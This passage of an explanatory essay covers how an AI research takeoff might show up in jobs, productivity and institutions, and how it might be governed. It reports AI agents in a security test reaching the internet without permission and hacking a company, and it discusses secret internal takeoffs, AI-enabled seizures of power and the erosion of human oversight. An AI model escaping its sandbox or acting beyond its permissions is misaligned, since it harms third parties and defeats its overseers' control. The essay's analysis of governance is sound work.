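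The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. Narayanan and his colleagues examined several companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure, so AI may have been an excuse. The count also misses jobs that disappear when companies use AI instead of replacing people who leave. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

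Call centres show a clearer decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Yet firms in the Philippines, a hub of the industry, added about 60,000 contact centre and business process workers in 2025, according to the industry's own association.

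A fall of about 5 percent in almost three years is small for work that chatbots seem well suited to do. Growing demand may explain part of this. If AI lets one worker handle twice as many enquiries, but customers also make twice as many, employment stays the same. Narayanan gives the example of translators, whose numbers have stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. People might want an almost unlimited amount of text translated once translation is cheap.

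Productivity figures may be slow to show even large gains in software. Total factor productivity, which measures output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year in American business from 1950 to 2023. The software sector makes up 2 percent of the economy. If the whole sector released 1.3 times as much, like the heaviest users of AI tools in Demirer and colleagues' data, total output would see a one-time rise of roughly half a percent. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

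Pay shows no sign of a boom either. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose about 3.7 percent, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. Inflation and interest rates also affect this comparison, and gains from AI could go to company owners first.

### Why a jump could still come later

These figures fit both a world where AI remains an ordinary technology and the early part of a path to explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past American growth, the path that ends in an explosion looks the same for 75 years as the path on which growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent. Which path growth follows in the simulation depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks, and no current statistic measures that.

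The formula for a perfect sector shows why the gains come so late. At an elasticity of 0.5, perfectly automating half the economy doubles output. Raising the automated share from 50 to 90 percent multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten. An economy could therefore have automated most of its tasks and received only a small part of the eventual gain.

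The data count against some forecasts of rapid growth from today's systems. GATE's default path has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, and the November job figures show no sign that this is about to happen. The data are much weaker evidence about a hard takeoff that starts inside a laboratory, because its first products would be better AI models, which take few people to build and might not be on sale.

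If a hard takeoff reached the wider economy, official figures would show it late. The November jobs report, for example, lowered the estimates of job growth for September and October by 78,000. Statisticians could still be revising the figures for the first month of a takeoff when it was half over.

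## Institutions, daily life and who sets the direction

Many institutions run on timetables set by law or by the length of a human life, and faster research does not shorten these. A government could, however, publish its statistics sooner.

### Elections, courts and schools

Americans elect a House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. If a six-month takeoff began on a random date, it would have a one in four chance of overlapping with a regular congressional election and a one in eight chance of overlapping with a presidential election. Most voters could only judge what their government had done after the takeoff was over.

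Courts move slowly too. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking an internal security test got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has sued OpenAI over it, but such a case can take years, so a judge may rule on models that OpenAI replaced long before.

A six-month takeoff would be shorter than a school year. The work that students are training for could change before they graduate, and a 45-year-old accountant cannot easily start again as an apprentice.

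Congress can take several years to act on a new technology. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in that time. He accepts that legislatures are often right to be slow, because governments have powers they should not use hastily.

Heads of government can move much faster. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks. A day later, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. A fast takeoff would therefore tend to move decisions from parliaments and courts to presidents, prime ministers and company executives, who can act in days but face less scrutiny.

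### What people would notice

Favaro and Clark, writing for the Anthropic Institute, expect most people to experience even full recursive self-improvement slowly, because "the felt pace of this future will still be set by the bottlenecks". More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, bring forward an election or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend.

Experience so far fits this. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started but acknowledged that robots were not yet walking the streets and that most people did not talk to AI all day.

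The same bottlenecks do less to delay harm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each recipient. Cyberattacks don't require their victims to adopt anything either. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

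People might also fail to notice the decisions that matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress in a decade would force governments to make several hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years, including whose orders an automated army obeys, whether AI systems can own property or vote, and who may claim resources in space. Two countries might let AI systems enforce a treaty so strictly that neither could leave it, even if both came to regret it.

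If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, they would have to make these choices as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the American government to a different and much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people would have to make some of the choices before those advisers were good enough to trust.

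Both arguments can be right, because one is about what people experience during a takeoff and the other is about what happens to them later. Someone could notice little more than a better assistant on their phone at the time, and find out afterwards that a few officials had decided who controls the army.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are less convincing on how permanent the results would be. Many regimes that were meant to last forever collapsed when their supporters deserted them. They reply that AI supporters could be copied without change and would never waver, which is plausible only if someone has worked out how to make AI reliably loyal. The choices would also be spread over time. Mining asteroids requires rockets and factories, so rules for space could probably wait longer than rules for automated research.

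### How a takeoff could stay inside a company

AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. The public knows this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either do not properly cover internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure.

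Some models may never go on sale. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that employees had begun to ask whether the companies could safely release some internal models. A company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Dean Ball, who now heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thinks governance inside the laboratories will matter more than most people realise. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that the idea would stay "hopelessly abstract" for anyone outside, and that this was his main reason for taking the job. Voters and most legislators cannot join a laboratory to understand how it is governed.

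A hidden takeoff could turn a small lead into a large one. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2 from "How automated research could speed itself up", a company two months ahead of its rival starts with software about four times as efficient. By the time the leader's software has improved a millionfold, the rival is still two months behind, but its software has improved only a thousandfold. The gap in efficiency is then a factor of a thousand, whereas under steady exponential growth it would have stayed at about four.

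This would weaken the checks that firms, states and citizens have on one another:

- A state with access to the leading system could turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one. Rivals who suspected this might attack first.
- A company could use a secret model to work out how to persuade the officials who regulate it.
- Citizens have always had some protection because rulers need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. Automating their jobs would remove it.

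Amodei also warns that somebody could use AI to seize power very quickly or in secret, and he runs one of the few companies that might be able to do so.

Several things could limit the leading company's power. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months, and a gap that short helps to spread power as long as progress is not accelerating much. AI may also become superhuman at programming or mathematics well before it does at everything else, which would give outsiders time to react. Finally, a government can intervene physically, because a company's data centres need electricity and stand on land where it can send the police. But it can only intervene in a takeoff it knows about, so secrecy is the company's main protection.

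### When choosing questions is your job

Researchers are the first to feel a change in the pace of research. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

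Some staff accounts of such a job are enthusiastic, while others describe a loss. One employee recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for help with a script, which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything, but each request to it is one fewer to a colleague. Another employee wrote that on days when everything works, it is hard not to think that "nothing I do matters".

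Anthropic chose these quotations, and its employees are not typical, so the quotations show how a researcher's job can change, not how often it does. Figures from other sources suggest that people still have plenty to do. OpenAI's agents still need help with many longer tasks. The technical workers METR surveyed reported a much smaller gain in the value of their work than in its speed, so someone has to decide which of the faster work is worthwhile.

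The skill of choosing research goals may become harder to acquire. At Anthropic, employees earn the right to choose goals by first carrying out tasks that others specify, and AI now does many of those tasks. A young researcher who never spends a week on a failed experiment may not learn to recognise the next one early. Laboratories could set aside problems for training, as pilots practise landing by hand, but a company in a race would be tempted to skip this training. Chan and colleagues have a related safety worry, that people who take less part in the research will lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong with it.

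If AI also becomes better than people at choosing questions, the remaining human work would be mostly oversight, and AI might take that over as well. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would take the professor's role and direct people or other AI systems. He has since written that people will need meaning and agency even more than income. He is optimistic that they can find both in a world where AI does everything better, but he leaves it to society to work out how.

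### Should AI systems set the direction?

Whether to hand authority to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

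Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to attribute the idea to him, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Amodei has previously said that people should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that they should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

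The executives therefore agree that AI should not govern. Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Setting a research agenda falls somewhere between the two. Designing the drug is a task, but choosing which diseases to work on first also decides who gets help first, as a government does.

Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two programmes. The first has a 60 percent chance of curing a disease that kills a thousand children a year, and the second has a 30 percent chance of relieving chronic pain in a million adults. A capable AI could improve both estimates, and might find a third programme that does more for everyone. But people who agreed on every estimate could still disagree about how much pain relief is worth a child's life.

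Almost everyone wants fewer car crashes, so a safety record can show that a machine drives better. An AI could build a similar record by predicting which research projects will succeed, although current models are still poor at judging untried plans. The comparison with cars fails because even a perfect record of predictions would not show that the AI had the right goals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a better case for relying on AI. They think well-chosen AI advice could greatly improve human judgement, even on political and ethical questions, and they worry that people will ignore it. An AI adviser could point out that a funding agency neglects a disease only because its patients have no lobby. Officials could accept the argument and change their priorities while still making the decision themselves.

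People who want humans to keep choosing the goals of research have to specify which humans should choose. At present a few executives decide what the strongest systems work on, and most of the public has no say. Humans also risk losing this choice without anyone deciding to give it up. If laboratories that let AI pick their projects got ahead, the others would follow, delegating a few more decisions at a time.

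The most defensible arrangement would let AI choose the means wherever people can check the results, while public bodies debate and set the aims of the research they pay for. This would work only as long as people understood the options well enough to reject one. The hardest case is research on AI itself, because it determines how capable the next AI adviser will be. Amodei accepts that "we may want limits" there and does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. The Straits Times observed in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not say where the limit should be.

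### Making research automation visible

Any limit would require outsiders to know how much of the research AI is doing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this, along with the pace of algorithmic progress, how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI workers, and any incidents with internal systems. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

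METR's work at Anthropic came close to this but showed the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, because Anthropic could redact much of METR's best evidence. The MP Liam Byrne raised these redactions with Burnham, who answered that he had been talking directly to the companies and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. A law could let inspectors show the full evidence to a regulator while keeping it from competitors.

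Amodei proposed stronger rules in June. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers, including automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block models that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss a takeoff before release, so Chan and colleagues suggest testing systems before companies use them internally.

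Chan and colleagues warn that a government with such powers could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favourite. Reporting carries less of this risk than a power to block and would be useful in either a hard or a soft takeoff, though it would not slow anything by itself.

### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote, "and we must make wise use of the time we gain." Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry days earlier, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei,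 Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described an industry divided within days over Amodei's call, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Anthropic itself told investors, in the documents for its November share sale, that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". METR's estimate of doubled progress mostly covers the months before Amodei's call, so it cannot show whether the call had any effect.

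A company that slows down alone mainly lets a rival take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the main obstacle to a pause. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips have many legitimate uses. The temptation to cheat would also grow with the pace of research, so it would be greatest when a pause mattered most. If everyone else stopped for six months, a company that secretly continued at twice the old pace would gain a year's worth of progress, and one that continued at twenty times the old pace would gain ten years' worth.

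Limiting research computing is the most practical way to slow AI research, because inspectors could monitor large data centres more easily than software. It would also be effective if Tadepalli is right about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra research compute. But a fixed limit would weaken over time, because with software efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips could do about six times as much after two years.

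Treaties have limited dangerous technologies before. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, but adds that such inspection systems took decades to build. Countries that distrust each other may also fear that a slowdown will favour whoever is least careful. That fear is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to improve inspection as to race.

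### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
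- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham told the committee that they might work inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could act on the second and third of these soon, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first for much stronger systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations". None of the four directly limits how fast companies may automate their research, and the G20 has no means of enforcing what its members agree. If AI progress stays at twice its old pace, AI will advance as much during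 a year of negotiation as it used to in two years.

Governments that wait for clearer evidence may lose the chance to agree to share power, which MacAskill and Moorhouse argue is feasible only before an intelligence explosion. A country that does not know whether it will lead has reason to accept limits on the leader, but much less reason once it is ahead. But rules written too early can miss the real dangers, as Amodei says many would have done in 2023. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing now on what to measure and how to respond to the results. For example, they could agree that inspectors will enter any laboratory whose pace of progress has tripled.
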